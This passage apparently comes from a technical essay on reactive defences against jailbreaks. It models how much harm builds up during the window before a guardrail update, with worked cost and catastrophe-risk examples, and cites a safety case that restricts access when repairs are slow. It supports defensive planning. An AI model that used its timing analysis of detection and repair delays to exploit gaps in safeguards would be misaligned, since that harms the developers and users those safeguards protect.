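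Sangfor's rule for releasing an update resembles part of this definition. Ming and colleagues' system releases a guardrail automatically only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The rule has no equivalent of δ_u because it sets no minimum score for threats that haven't appeared yet.

A defender who retrains from scratch on every known attack may meet both error limits but need a long recovery time. Dai and colleagues (2025) instead train their image classifiers for 100 passes through the data at first and only ten for each update. They also penalize large changes in the classifier's raw scores, which helps with both limits. On one sequence of attacks, this penalty raised accuracy against the worst of three kinds of attack by about 5.5%.

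Those classifiers have an easier task than most reactive defenders, because the developer knows how to generate each new attack. A company that has only a few suspicious inputs may not know the correct label for each one, what it looked like before the attacker changed it, or whether somebody planted it to corrupt training.

### How much harm fits in the response window?

A defender can make a rough estimate of the harm that a new attack will do before the defence stops it:

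harm = successful attacks per day × harm per attack × response window in days

Suppose a new jailbreak works on a company's chatbot 50 times a day and costs the company $20 each time. Nobody notices for five days, and the repair then takes 90 hours, the slow end of Sangfor's old process. The jailbreak works for 8.75 days and costs the company $8,750. If an automated repair takes 24 hours instead, the jailbreak works for six days and costs $6,000.

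Automation has cut the repair time by 73% but the harm by only 31%, because most of the response window passes before anyone notices the attack. Cutting the time to notice from five days to one would reduce the harm to $2,000. Ming and colleagues' figure of 16 to 24 hours excludes the time before staff have the evidence of a new threat, so it is shorter than the full response window.

Updating on a fixed schedule adds further delay. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guardrail that searches for newly published jailbreaks and research on a schedule its owner chooses, such as weekly or monthly. If an attack is published at a random time, the guardrail would take an average of three and a half days to find it with weekly searches and about 15 days with monthly ones. For this company, that delay means $3,500 or $15,000 of harm before the repair begins. Attackers may also have been using the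 jailbreak before anyone published it.

If new threats appear as often as they did at Sangfor, the company will face about 90 a year. At $6,000 each, they would cost $540,000 a year. A broader defence that stopped half of them from the start would save $270,000 a year, so it is worth buying if its computing and wrongly refused requests cost less than that. Otherwise, the company should rely on reacting to known attacks.

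The formula assumes that attacks arrive at a steady rate. If they come in a burst, most of the harm may happen at the start of the window. The PaperCut attacker broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, too fast for any repair process to have helped them.

It also treats harm as something that adds up, which makes little sense for a disaster. Suppose each unrepaired jailbreak carries a one in 1,000 chance per day of leading to a catastrophe. With 90 new jailbreaks a year, each repaired after six days, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a year is 1 − e^(−0.54), or about 42%. Repairing each one after a single day reduces the chance to about 9%, which is still far too high. To reach 1%, the company would need both one-day repairs and a daily risk of about one in 9,000, which it could achieve by making new jailbreaks harder to find or less useful.

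*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that estimates how much risk would build up over the next month if its safeguards suddenly stopped working, and keeps that estimate below a fixed limit. One month is the example's conservative estimate of how long the developer would need to notice and correct a problem. If a repair would take too long, the developer can end the exposure by restricting access to the model.

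Some catastrophic harms also take time to carry out. Clymer and colleagues consider novices who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, while the developer retrains the model and its classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. If a novice needs help every day for two weeks, and the developer finds and blocks each jailbreak within a day, the novice needs about 14 different jailbreaks, though one is enough if the novice can get all the answers on the first day.
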